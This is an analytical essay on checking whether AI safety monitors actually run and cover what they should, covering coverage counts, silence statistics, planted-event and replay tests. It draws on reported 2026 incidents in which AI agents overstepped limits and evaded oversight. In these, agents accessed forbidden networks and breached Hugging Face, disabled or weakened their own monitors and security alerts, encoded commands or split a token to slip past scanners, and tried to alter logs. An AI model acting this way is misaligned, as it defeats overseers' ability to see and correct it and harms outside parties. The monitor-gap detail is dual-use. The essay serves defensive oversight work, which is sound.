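Other people and tools did notice problems. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Responders traced the alert to agents using the message board, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

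The security team opened an incident on 5 July, after an outage. It repaired the affected infrastructure, and evaluations resumed. OpenAI writes that the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. If Axios's account of the June alert is correct, responders had found the same board eight days earlier, but the people who knew about it or had it recorded in their tickets were not handling the July incident.

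Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. A further alert at OpenAI on 19 July finally led to a wider investigation, and on 20 July staff connected OpenAI's own agents to the attack, at least four days after Hugging Face learned of it.

A detector raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who received it lacked either the background or the rules to treat it as serious. The timeline in OpenAI's post lists the 19 July alert but leaves out this earlier one, which Axios took from the company's longer technical report. Someone who used only the timeline could conclude that the monitoring raised no alerts until 19 July and that the company needed a better detector.

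OpenAI's remedies address both problems. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the stronger Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. It has also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The coverage rule is specific enough to check, but it leaves out weaker models and any evaluation without tools, so a safety case for those would need other support.

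### Sorting the cases by cause

| Monitor | Cause | Length of the gap | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX "AOA Disagree" alert | Never active on most aircraft | From first delivery, in 2017 | Boeing's engineers, within months |
| Buncefield emergency stop button | Never active | Unknown | Investigators, perhaps some staff before them |
| Buncefield high-level switch | Disabled by accident | Up to 17 months, on and off | Staff had doubts, investigators found the cause |
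| Guam altitude warning | Disabled on purpose | 30 months before the crash | Evaluators in 1995, investigators in 1997 |
| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors | Out of scope | Unpublished | OpenAI, after the attack |
| Equifax traffic inspection | Failed silently | 10 months before the breach, or 19 in all | Staff replacing the certificate |
| OpenAI's audit log | Failed silently | 81 to 110 days | A customer |
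| OpenAI's security alert of 27 June | Alert without adequate response | 22 days until an alert led to action | On-call staff, the same day |

Some of these cases could go in other categories. The Guam warning still worked in a narrow ring, so the rest of the airspace could be classed as out of scope. The Buncefield switch gave no sign that it was off, so it was also a silent failure. The table sorts each case by what someone would have had to change to make the monitoring work. On Guam, that was a setting and the false alarms that had led staff to choose it. At Buncefield, it was the lever on the switch, and the manufacturer later added a pin to stop the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

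The cause of a monitoring failure matters because the obvious repair often fails. If someone disabled a monitor for a reason, turning it back on will bring back the problem that led them to disable it. A monitor that failed silently can be running again within hours, as OpenAI's audit log was, but it can fail the same way a year later unless a separate check detects when it stops. When an activity is outside a monitor's scope, the monitor's own indicators all look healthy, and the only way to find the gap is to start from a list of the activities that need monitoring. A more sensitive detector would probably have made things worse for the staff on call in June, who already had an alert and needed to know what it meant.

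AI agents can also disable monitors. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine coding work had left monitoring weakened or absent, and that some workloads had started without it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Some people knew about most of these gaps. Boeing's engineers knew about the missing alert, and staff in three parts of the FAA had agreed to restrict the Guam warning. Supervisors at Buncefield trusted the equipment so little that one asked for a backup switch, and others kept a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full. This knowledge never reached the documents others relied on, so a reviewer of a safety case should talk to the people who operate the monitor as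 well as those who wrote about it. In the cases of the expired certificate and the missing log setting, interviews might have turned up nothing, because nobody seems to have understood what had stopped until the end.

The reviewer of the agent service has seen a settings page on which the detector is disabled. An engineer could have turned it off, as on Guam, but it could equally have arrived disabled, as on the 737 MAX. If it arrived disabled, the company would have no earlier period of protection to point to, and the safety case would have been wrong from the day it was approved.

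### Why published cases cannot give a rate

The eight cases in the table don't show how common such gaps are. A gap is included only if something, usually an accident, made people look for it and somebody then published what they found. Eight published cases would mean 16 gaps if half of all gaps were found and published, or 800 if one in a hundred were. Nobody knows the true proportion, and it surely differs between an air crash, which the law requires officials to investigate, and a fault inside a private company.

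Companies have often kept quiet about incidents when they had a choice. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had just published their own account after finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The audit-log failure became public without any known harm, but in that case the company had to notify customers whose records had gaps.

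After the Guam crash, the FAA recertified the altitude warning at all 193 sites that had one (FlightGlobal gives 191). It found one problem, at Fayetteville, North Carolina, where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. The FAA also flew aircraft at 23 sites to see whether the warning would respond. At Florence, South Carolina, it discovered a previously unknown area where the warning was inhibited.

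One fault in 23 flights gives a rough estimate of eight faulty sites among the 193. Even if the FAA picked the 23 at random, which it may not have done, the result would fit anything from the single known site to about forty. The recertification had apparently missed Florence, so its one fault in 193 was probably an undercount. According to the NTSB chronology, one reason such faults could persist is that neither the ground inspection nor the flight inspection had to include the altitude warning when the FAA put a new radar into service.

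Published cases are also an unreliable guide to how common each cause is. An unanswered alert leaves a timestamped record that investigators can find and journalists can quote. If monitoring never covered an activity, it leaves no such record, and investigators discover the gap only by asking what monitoring should have been in place. Incident reports may therefore over-represent unanswered alerts and under-represent gaps in scope.

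A missing monitor also hides the harm that would have drawn attention to its absence. Suppose the agent service's detector has been off for 90 days. At two harmful sessions a day, there have been about 180. A working detector would have caught around 171 of them, and the company would have a file on each. Instead, it has files only on sessions that customers complained about, and its managers could honestly believe that this was their safest quarter.

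## Records that show a monitor is running

The agent service's reviewer knows from the settings page that the detector is off now, but not when it stopped or whether it ever worked. To find out, the reviewer needs records that the service produced while it ran. Six kinds are worth requesting, roughly from weakest to strongest: a configuration file, a deployment record, a heartbeat, a count of events scored, the alerts delivered and the responses logged. The stronger records can exist only if more of the monitoring system works. Someone can write a configuration file for a detector that was never built, but responding to an alert requires the detector to have raised one. The strongest records cover the fewest sessions, however. On a normal day the detector would produce 20,000 scores and only about 22 alerts, so the reviewer needs the weaker records too.

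### Settings, installations and heartbeats

A configuration file lists the settings that the detector should use, including whether it is on, which data it reads and its alarm threshold. The file can reveal a bad setting, such as a threshold of 0.98 where the safety case has 0.8. But many programs read their settings only when they start. If an engineer corrects the file on Monday and nobody restarts the detector until Friday, the file will not match the settings the detector is using for four days. A file that lists the detector as "disabled" may be out of date in the same way, so the reviewer checks whether the detector has produced any scores today, and finds none.

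A deployment record lists which version of the monitor engineers installed, on which machines and when. Its main use is to check whether a test report applies to the live system. If the company measured its 95% detection rate on version 12 and the record shows version 14, the rate is for a different version of the monitor. The record can mislead if the installation finished but the monitor then failed to start, or if only eight of ten machines took the new version and the record has a single entry marked "success".

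A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence shows that a monitor has stopped. If the detector sends one every minute, and a separate program pages an engineer when three in a row fail to arrive, the engineer should learn of a crash within a few minutes. The signal shows only that the code sending it is running. If that code has its own loop, it can keep sending after the scoring has jammed. A heartbeat from the altitude warning on Guam would have looked normal until the plane crashed. A more useful heartbeat includes the time of the last session scored. The program that listens for it should run on other machines, because if a power cut stopped both, nobody would be paged.

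### Scores against sessions

The count of sessions scored is the first record that can show coverage, provided it can be compared with the number of sessions the service handled. If a monitor scored 20,000 sessions in a day, it covered all of them if the service handled 20,000, but only half if the service handled 40,000.

The total number of sessions has to come from a source other than the detector. Suppose a software update sends half the sessions to a storage location that the detector doesn't read. The detector receives 10,000 sessions, scores all of them and reports complete coverage. The billing system, which charges customers for each session, would still show 20,000. Billing is a good comparison because a different team runs it and customers complain when it is wrong. It may leave out free trials and employees' test sessions, so the reviewer should ask what it excludes. The reviewer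 should also check that the two counts don't draw on the same feed. If they do, both would miss the same sessions and still match.

Totals can also agree by accident. If the detector scored 19,000 of 20,000 sessions and, after a fault, scored 1,000 of them again, the totals would match even though it never examined 1,000 sessions. Matching scores to sessions by ID would expose this. The scores themselves are also worth checking, because a detector that returned only zeros for a day would still produce the right count. The company should also keep separate counts for each type of session, as OpenAI now does for its audit log.

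Old scores can help a reviewer determine whether the detector is running. If the agent service's stored scores stop at a date three months ago, the detector once processed live sessions, and the reviewer can ask what changed that day. If there are no stored scores, either the detector never ran or the company has deleted its scores.

### Alerts and responses

An alert that reaches a person shows that collection, scoring, comparison and delivery all worked for that session. Other alerts may have been lost on the way, so the reviewer should compare the detector's list of alerts with the list of those received. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. In the agent service, a change like that would leave the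 heartbeat and the count of scores looking normal.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside customers, explains how customers' software can receive alerts about their agents. OpenAI sends a message containing only an ID. The customer's software acknowledges the message, then uses the ID to fetch the details. The acknowledgement therefore proves that a computer received an ID, but does not show that anyone read the alert. The software also has to handle duplicate deliveries, so a count of messages can exceed the count of alerts. If it cannot fetch the details, it may get the same error whether the record is missing, incomplete or inaccessible. OpenAI warns customers that the alerts are not a complete audit history.

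A log of responses is the strongest of the six records, but readers may still infer too much from its entries. In OpenAI's customer system, each alert has a field for whether monitoring paused the request. A value of "true" means that OpenAI registered a block. OpenAI cautions that this does not confirm that the agent stopped, or that anyone reversed what it had already done, and advises customers to check their own records of the task. The agent service's reviewer can do the same by sampling sessions logged as "stopped" and looking for commands that the agent issued afterwards.

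An accurate entry can also record a bad decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that OpenAI's staff answered the alert of 27 June, but the evaluation continued. In a log that recorded only whether staff answered alerts on time, this could have counted as a success. Timestamps sometimes reveal poor responses. If an engineer closed all of a day's alerts within one minute at five o'clock, probably nobody read the sessions.

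### What OpenAI's 99.9% counted

In a March 2026 post on how it monitors internal coding agents for misalignment, OpenAI wrote that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor was another of its models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which received everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, and the company was working to monitor that too.

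The figure's denominator was the traffic of coding agents inside OpenAI. As worded, it left out customers' agents and any training runs or evaluations that didn't count as coding traffic. The figure could therefore be true even though nobody was monitoring the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the July attack.

A hypothetical company runs 100,000 coding sessions a day and monitors 99,900 of them. It also runs 5,000 evaluations a day and monitors none. Its monitoring covers 99.9% of coding sessions, 95.1% of all runs and 0% of evaluations, and all three figures are correct. If the evaluations are where agents try to break into software, a safety case about break-ins needs to use the 0% figure.

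METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, later estimated that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. This estimate and the March figure cover different traffic at different times, so they don't contradict each other. But METR's estimate shows that the March figure could give little support to a claim about OpenAI's agents in general.

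Traffic that is eligible for monitoring may also go unreviewed. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research, its partner in the exercise, found that about 10% of the coding traffic meant for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July because the system didn't check one routine type of event. If the same share of all eligible traffic was missed, which is an assumption made only for this calculation, the monitor would have reviewed between 68% and 85% of the total.

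Coverage can also differ between links in the chain. For outside customers, OpenAI monitors all requests made through its Responses API by the models in the scheme, but it can automatically stop a conversation only if the request preserves the conversation's context in one of three ways. For other requests, it can send an alert if the customer has set up a way to receive one. A safety case that relies on stopping the agent therefore needs to state the share of requests that monitoring can stop, which may be much lower than the share it covers.

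By the end of October, OpenAI was describing its coverage by workload. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* lists every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and "most workloads" for models that OpenAI judges more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The claim about every run and evaluation is easier to check than a single percentage, because one unmonitored evaluation of Astra would disprove it. "Most workloads" is harder to use, because nine out of ten workloads could be monitored while the tenth carried half the traffic.

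### How gaps compound

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one session, so even a small chance of a monitor missing each one adds up. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of missing any given action, independently of the others. Over 100 actions, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the chance of missing each action is 0.1%, the chance of missing at least one is about 10% over 100 actions and 63% over 1,000.

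These odds matter most when a single action can do the damage, such as deleting a customer's files. Breaking into an account usually takes several steps, and a monitor may need to detect only one of them to raise an alert. If an attack takes five steps and each has an independent 0.01 chance of falling in a gap, the chance of missing all five is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion.

If the monitor instead covers every action in 99 of 100 equally busy workloads and none in the other, average coverage is still 99%. The chance of missing every step of the five-step attack rises from one in ten billion to one in a hundred, even though the chance that a randomly chosen run of 100 actions includes an unmonitored one falls from 63% to 1%. The chance of missing the whole attack is higher still if attacks are more common in the unmonitored workload.

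The known gaps at OpenAI are mostly clustered in this way, affecting a whole programming interface, a whole class of evaluations, and a set of local installations. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Engineers give an agent its tools and interfaces, while other teams maintain the rules and monitors for overseeing it on different timetables. When somebody adds a tool, everything the agent does with it may go unseen until somebody else extends the monitor. In McCann's example, an agent's outgoing emails pass through a filter for sensitive data, but the agent puts the data into a web address and sends it out through its browser, which the filter doesn't cover.

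This argument is about how companies build systems, not how often such gaps occur. McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, proposes forcing every outside action through a single checkpoint. That would make coverage complete by design, and the checkpoint could supply the count of actions that a reviewer needs for comparison. McCann acknowledges that decisions made at the checkpoint could still be wrong.

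A reviewer can use the company's counts to test whether unscored actions cluster in particular runs. Suppose there are 1,000 runs of 100 actions each, and 1% of all actions are unscored. If the gaps were independent, about 366 runs would have no gap, 370 would have one, and about 18 would have four or more. If instead 990 runs are fully scored and ten have no scores at all, the reviewer should find out what those ten have in common.

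The independence assumption also fails if agents look for gaps. OpenAI's March announcement described cases of coding agents encoding their commands to get around monitors. A gap that an agent can find and reuse deserves more weight than its share of the traffic.

### What silence means

Sometimes the only thing a reviewer has to go on is that no alerts have arrived. How much this says about the monitor depends on how many alerts a working one would have raised. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

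P(running | silence) = P(running) × P(silence | running) ÷ [P(running) × P(silence | running) + P(stopped) × P(silence | stopped)]

Suppose the reviewer is initially 90% sure that the monitor is running. A stopped monitor raises no alerts, so P(silence | stopped) is 1. If alerts arise independently at a steady rate, and a running monitor raises an average of *m* alerts over the period, then P(silence | running) is e^(−m).

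At the agent service's stated rates, *m* is about 22 for one day: roughly 20 false alarms and 1.9 harmful sessions caught. The chance that a working detector stays silent all day is e^(−22), or about 3 in 10 billion, and so

P(running | silence) = 0.9 × 0.00000000028 ÷ (0.9 × 0.00000000028 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.0000000025.

After a whole day without an alert, the detector is almost certainly not running. There was reason to suspect this much earlier, because the probability that it is running falls to 50% after about two hours and 24 minutes without an alert.

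A monitor for a rarer kind of event might raise an alert every ten days on average, or 0.1 a day. Over a week *m* is 0.7, and a working monitor has about a 50% chance of raising no alerts:

P(running | silence) = 0.9 × 0.497 ÷ (0.9 × 0.497 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.82.

A silent week lowers the belief that the monitor is running only from 90% to 82%. The table gives results for other rates and periods, all starting from 90%.

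| Alerts expected a day | Length of silence | Chance of that silence if running | Belief that it is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 hour | 40% | 78% |
| 22 | 1 day | 3 in 10 billion | Almost zero |
| 2.1 | 1 day | 12% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 1 week | 50% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 30 days | 5% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 90 days | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The agent service would have the rate of 2.1 if its engineers cut false alarms a hundredfold. The false alarms happen to serve as a heartbeat, and without them a day's silence would leave the reviewer close to undecided about whether the monitor was running. A more precise detector therefore makes it more important to have a real heartbeat or planted events, which are harmless events inserted on purpose that a working monitor should flag.

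When alerts come in bursts, the formula overstates how strongly a silent day suggests that the detector is off. Suppose one customer's unusual job typically sets off 11 false alarms together, so the 22 alerts a day come in two bursts. If the detector is running, the chance of a silent day is e^(−2), or 14%, so a silent day lowers the belief that it is running only to 55%. If the company has records from a period when the detector was definitely running, the share of silent days in them gives a better estimate of this chance than the formula does.

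An absence of alerts also doesn't show which part of the monitoring system has failed, and a steady flow of alerts doesn't prove that every part works. If half the agent service's sessions stopped reaching the detector, about 11 alerts would still arrive each day, and a busy engineer might welcome the drop without investigating it.

### When records go stale

Each operating record applies only to a particular period and software version. If sessions move to a new storage location, last month's coverage figure becomes unreliable. A new threshold doesn't affect coverage, but it changes the expected number of alerts, so the likelihood of a period without alerts has to be recalculated. A change to the model behind the agent is the hardest to notice, because the detector can catch less while all six records look the same.

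In that case, what changes is the model's monitorability, OpenAI's term for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, OpenAI says a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. A detection rate measured on an older model may therefore overstate how often an unchanged monitor would catch problems in a newer one. OpenAI accepts the general point that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

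Outside estimates also become outdated. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, while the company was already expanding it, and that their summary came out on 22 October. A safety case written in November could cite the 75% to 94% estimate as evidence of past coverage, but would need newer records to show current coverage.

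Some changes are so gradual that nobody thinks of them as changes. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the term practical drift for a system's movement away from its approved level of risk while in use. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along the runway. To get aircraft off the runway faster in good weather, the operator might let them stray further from the centre line. If nothing goes wrong, relaxing the limit again seems safe. The agent service could drift in the same way if its engineers raised the threshold to 0.85 and later to 0.9, and customers didn't complain either time.

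To catch drift, Denney and Pai attach indicators to the safety case. An indicator has a metric, a threshold that the metric should or should not reach, and an exposure, which is the time or number of events to measure over. For the aircraft, one indicator might be no more than one overrun off the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. Overruns are too rare to give early warning, so Denney and Pai also define indicators for the individual safeguards, such as how often the camera system fails to disengage when it should. The equivalent for the agent service would be the number of unscored sessions, which engineers can count every day, even though they may never hear about many of the harmful sessions.

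A coverage rule allows longer outages when coverage is measured over a longer period. If the detector must score 99% of sessions over 30 days, it could be off for about seven hours at once without breaking the rule. If the 99% applies to each day separately, it could be off for only about 14 minutes a day.

Earlier methods for linking measurements to a safety case could show which claim had failed, but Denney and Pai also want to calculate how much the risk has changed. Suppose the agent service has two harmful sessions a day and the detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions it scores. If it scores every session, it misses an average of 0.1 harmful sessions a day. If coverage falls to 90%, another 0.2 never reach the detector and it misses 0.09 of those that do, for a total of 0.29, nearly triple the original number. Denney and Pai offer their own numbers only as illustrations, and their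 software for the method was at a preliminary stage, so the paper supports the design of such indicators better than it supports their success in use.

Indicators can also become outdated. If the agent service opened a second interface with a separate billing system, the session and score counts would both leave out the new interface's sessions, and reported coverage would stay at 100%. Whoever approves a software release should therefore check that each count still includes every source.

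## Tests with planted events and replayed incidents

Operating records cover only the activity that passed through the service. If no agent broke into an account last month, the detector's logs don't show whether it would have caught a break-in, even if it was running properly. The company can find out by staging a break-in (a planted event) or by running the detector on the records of an old incident (a replay test).

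A planted event at the agent service would go unnoticed today because the detector is off. Testing becomes useful once somebody has turned the detector back on and the company wants to rely on it again.

### Following one event to the end

Suppose the company opens an email account that nobody uses, leaves the password in a file and starts a session under a test customer's name. The agent, or a script standing in for it, finds the password and logs in without permission. The login harms nobody, since the company owns the account. A tester writes down the time of each step:

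- 14.00: The agent logs in.
- 14.01: A copy of the session reaches the detector.
- 14.03: The detector gives the session 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.8, and sends an alert.
- 14.12: The engineer on duty opens the alert.
- 14.20: The engineer stops the agent.
- 14.21: The tester checks that the agent has issued no more commands.

This end-to-end test passes only if every step in the chain works. It also measures the time from the harmful act to the stop, here 20 minutes. If no alert arrives, the tester can work backwards to find the step that failed.

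Most published detection rates, including the agent service's 95%, come from a different kind of test, in which engineers run the detector by itself on stored data.

| Fault | Detector alone on stored sessions | Planted event in the live service |
|---|---|---|
| Detector turned off | Misses it | Finds it |
| Sessions going to a folder that the detector doesn't read | Misses it | Finds it if the test session goes there too |
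| Threshold raised to 0.98 | Finds it only if the test copies the live setting | Finds it if the event scores below 0.98 |
| Detector weak on one kind of attack | Finds it if the recordings include that kind | Finds it if the event is of that kind |
| Nobody on duty at weekends | Misses it | Finds it only at a weekend |
| A stop command that doesn't stop the agent | Misses it | Finds it |

Stored data still allows far more tests than planted events do. A company can score a thousand recorded attacks in an hour and sort the misses by type, whereas each end-to-end test takes an engineer's time. A sensible company uses stored data to estimate the detection rate and planted events to check that the live chain behaves like the one tested on stored data.

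The engineer on duty shouldn't know that a test is coming, or the nine minutes before the alert was opened will be a poor measure of how quickly engineers respond to real alerts. But somebody has to know, because an engineer who believes the break-in is real might shut down the whole service. A person outside the duty team can keep the list of planted events and call off the response once it has gone far enough.

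Tests can also stop exercising the route that a real alert would take. For example, staff who are tired of the tests might add a filter that sends alerts about the test customer to a separate folder. A test can also disable the monitor, as at Buncefield, where the test lever could leave the switch disabled. The last step should therefore always be to check that the monitor is back in its normal state.

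According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company is adding deception-based tripwires and automated probers that regularly test whether its controls are operating. A tripwire, which might be a fake password that no legitimate program has a reason to touch, catches real intruders. A prober attempts a forbidden action to see whether the controls respond. According to the report, checking a control once is not enough, because gaps can appear when several apparently unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. This work was still in progress in August 2026. A safety case that relied on the probers would need a log of their tests, including dates and failures.

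### How many detections without a miss

One successful test shows that the chain worked once. To support a claim about how often the monitor misses events, the company needs a series of tests, and a simple formula gives the number required.

If a monitor misses a share *p* of events, the chance that it catches *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The company wants *n* large enough that a monitor with an unacceptable miss rate would be unlikely to get through. For 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less. Solving for *n* gives

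n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − miss rate),

rounded up to the next whole number. At 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5% needs 59 detections without a miss, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is 58.4. A miss rate below 1% needs 299, and one below 0.1% needs 2,995. As a shortcut, divide three by the miss rate.

The 95% means that a monitor with a miss rate of 5% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 5%.

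Detecting 59 planted events in a row would support the agent service's claim of a 95% detection rate, but a detector that catches exactly 95% of events has only a 4.8% chance of passing that test. Even a detector that misses just 1% of events would fail almost half the time. A company that expects a few misses should plan to run more tests. For example, 93 tests with at most one miss support the same claim as 59 with none.

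The company has to choose the number of tests before it starts. If it runs five series of 59 tests and reports only the best, a detector with a 5% miss rate has about a 22% chance of producing at least one series with no misses. A reviewer should ask for every test since the first series began, including any that someone dismissed as "set up wrongly".

The formula also rests on three assumptions, and planted events can easily break all of them.

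The calculation treats the trials as independent. If the company plants the same login 59 times and the detector recognises it once, the detector will probably recognise it every time, so the 59 trials provide little more evidence than one. Similarly, 59 different events planted on one Tuesday morning, with one engineer on duty, provide little more evidence about the human response than a single event would.

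The planted events also have to resemble real ones. OpenAI's account of how it measures alignment reports that newer models are better at spotting artificial data and obstacles that seem to have been placed as a test. An agent that suspects a test may act or reason differently, so a monitor that reads its reasoning may be tested on an unrepresentative event. The direction of the error is hard to predict. OpenAI was surprised to find that models that often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Replacing the agent with a script avoids this problem but produces no reasoning for the monitor to read.

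AI systems that OpenAI calls auditor agents can supply more varied events. They alter a model's tasks and surroundings to provoke misbehaviour, then adapt their next attempt to what the model did. They have caught models using other people's passwords and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI points out that provoking such failures also lets it test whether its safeguards would detect them.

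Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout the series. Strictly speaking, a new version of the detector or of the model behind the agent restarts the count. Spreading tests over many days and shifts makes it easier to keep them independent, but it also leaves more time for the system to change. At one test a day, 299 tests take almost ten months, and few AI companies leave a monitor unchanged for that long.

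The company can partly avoid this problem by testing the chain in two parts. It might plant 299 varied events in a week and intercept the alerts just before they page anyone, then let alerts from another 59 reach the engineers over two months. If there are no misses, the automated part misses less than 1% and the human part less than 5%, so the whole chain misses less than about 6%. Confidence in the combined figure falls to 90%, because either series could have had no misses by luck. The figure also assumes that the intercepted alerts would have reached somebody, which the 59 full tests check.

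### How often to test

A monitor that passed every test in March may have stopped working in April. Industrial engineers have the same problem with shut-off valves and high-level switches, which sit idle for months but must work when needed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, the standard for process plants such as refineries, distinguish failures that a device's own diagnostics reveal from those that stay hidden. To find the hidden failures, operators run a proof test at regular intervals and repair whatever it reveals.

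If hidden failures strike at random, each begins on average halfway between two tests and lasts until the next one. So for a single device

average share of time dead and unnoticed ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2.

Suppose the agent service's detector fails silently once a year. With monthly tests, the formula gives an expected downtime of 1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 4%. The last column of the table assumes two harmful sessions a day, of which a working detector would catch 95%.

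| Test interval | Average share of time dead and unnoticed | Time per year | Extra harmful sessions missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 4.2% | 15 days | 29 |
| Week | 0.96% | 3.5 days | 7 |
| Day | 0.14% | 12 hours | 1 |
| Hour | 0.006% | 30 minutes | 0.04 |

With monthly tests, the detector would miss about 9% of events, made up of the 4.2% that occur while it is not working and 5% of the rest. The safety case allows for only 5%. Daily tests would reduce the total to about 5.1%, and a better detector would then help much more than more frequent testing.

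The formula is an approximation that works when failures are rare compared with tests. With one test a year it gives 50%, while the exact answer is 37%, because a detector that has already failed cannot fail again. The formula also leaves out repair time. If engineers take two days to fix each failure, the detector is down for another 0.55% of the year, four times as long as the unnoticed downtime under daily testing. However, the company knows about the repair downtime and can act on it.

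Software usually stops working because somebody changed something, so its failures are less random than those of a corroding valve. Planting an event straight after every update to the detector, the agent or the storage system would catch many failures within minutes. Scheduled tests are still necessary to catch expired certificates and changes that nobody thought were connected with monitoring. OpenAI's missing audit events are an example of the latter. A daily script that performed one action of each type and checked the log for the entries would have exposed the gap within a day instead of after 81 to 110 days.

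Few tests reveal every kind of failure. A planted event that always enters through one interface cannot show that sessions from another have stopped arriving, and a weekday test won't find an empty weekend roster. Safety engineers call the share of hidden failures that a test can reveal its proof-test coverage. The rest stay hidden until a fuller test, so the calculation has two parts:

share of time dead ≈ (revealed share × failure rate × short interval / 2) + (unrevealed share × failure rate × long interval / 2).

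Suppose the daily test reveals 80% of failures and the other 20% are found only by a full yearly inspection. The failures found by the daily test contribute 0.8 × (1/365) / 2, or 0.11%, and the rest contribute 0.2 × 1 / 2, or 10%. A company that looked only at its daily tests would report 0.14% when the true figure was about 10%.

Running the quick test every hour would hardly change this, because almost all the dead time comes from failures that the test can't detect. A monthly full inspection would reduce the total to about 0.9%. The company could also widen the daily test by rotating the planted event through every interface, shift and type of harm. The 80% figure is a guess unless somebody has listed the ways the monitor can fail and tried each one.

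### The replay in OpenAI's July post

OpenAI has published the results of replay tests on two sets of incidents. Its July 2026 post describes the first tests, which the company ran some weeks earlier, before it restored access to its model for very long tasks. OpenAI reran the model in "a small set" of internal environments where it had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards, including the whole-session monitor, which can pause a session and alert the user. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

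The post does not give the number of environments or actions. If the set had contained ten serious actions and the safeguards had caught them all, solving the formula for the miss rate would give an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. With 20 serious actions, the limit would be 14%. These results would be a reasonable basis for cautiously restoring access to a few people, as OpenAI did, but would not support a claim that the monitor catches nearly everything.

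OpenAI describes three of the misses, so readers can question how it judged their severity. In one, the model started a second coding agent with an unnecessary setting that removes safety checks. In another, it searched other machines but failed to get into those belonging to OpenAI employees other than the user. In the third, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it ran.

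The last two misses did little damage partly because the model's attempts failed. A monitor that overlooks an attempt to kill every process has missed the same behaviour even if the machine is too slow to carry it out. If testers grade misses by the damage they led to, luck can improve the monitor's score. It would be better to grade them by what the action would have done if it had worked, which fits thezvi's demand that blocked attempts count as incidents.

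Another difficulty, according to a footnote in the July post, is that the model in a replay doesn't always try the same misaligned action again, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If the monitor raises no alert, that may be because the model behaved well. Somebody has to read the new sessions and count the misaligned actions before calculating a detection rate.

OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company would learn of many such cases through the safeguards themselves.

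### The Hugging Face replay and hindsight

OpenAI's post of 29 October on detecting misalignment covers tests with recorded incidents and simulated attacks separately from audits of current traffic and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard). For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran its expanded monitors over the recorded July activity. The Tribune reports that the monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

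A recorded incident is useful for testing because it is certain to contain the misbehaviour. The test depends on the records being complete, which is a concern with agents that tried to deceive the software grading them. OpenAI's technical report describes agents attempting to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but OpenAI found no attempt that had changed the logs its monitors read.

A replay can show when the first alert would have come, but not that the alert would have ended the incident, because the recorded events can't change in response. If a safeguard had blocked an action at 10.00, everything after that would have gone differently, and not necessarily better. In an example from another task in OpenAI's July post, a scanner stopped a model from using a login token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when it needed them.

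OpenAI believes that responders would have had time to intervene before the models could reach external services. The time does look ample. Even if the alert took 30 minutes and staff used their full 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, more than 29 hours would remain before the breach. But staff might not have intervened, since those who received an alert on 27 June let the evaluation continue. The replay tested the detector and, at most, the sending of the alert.

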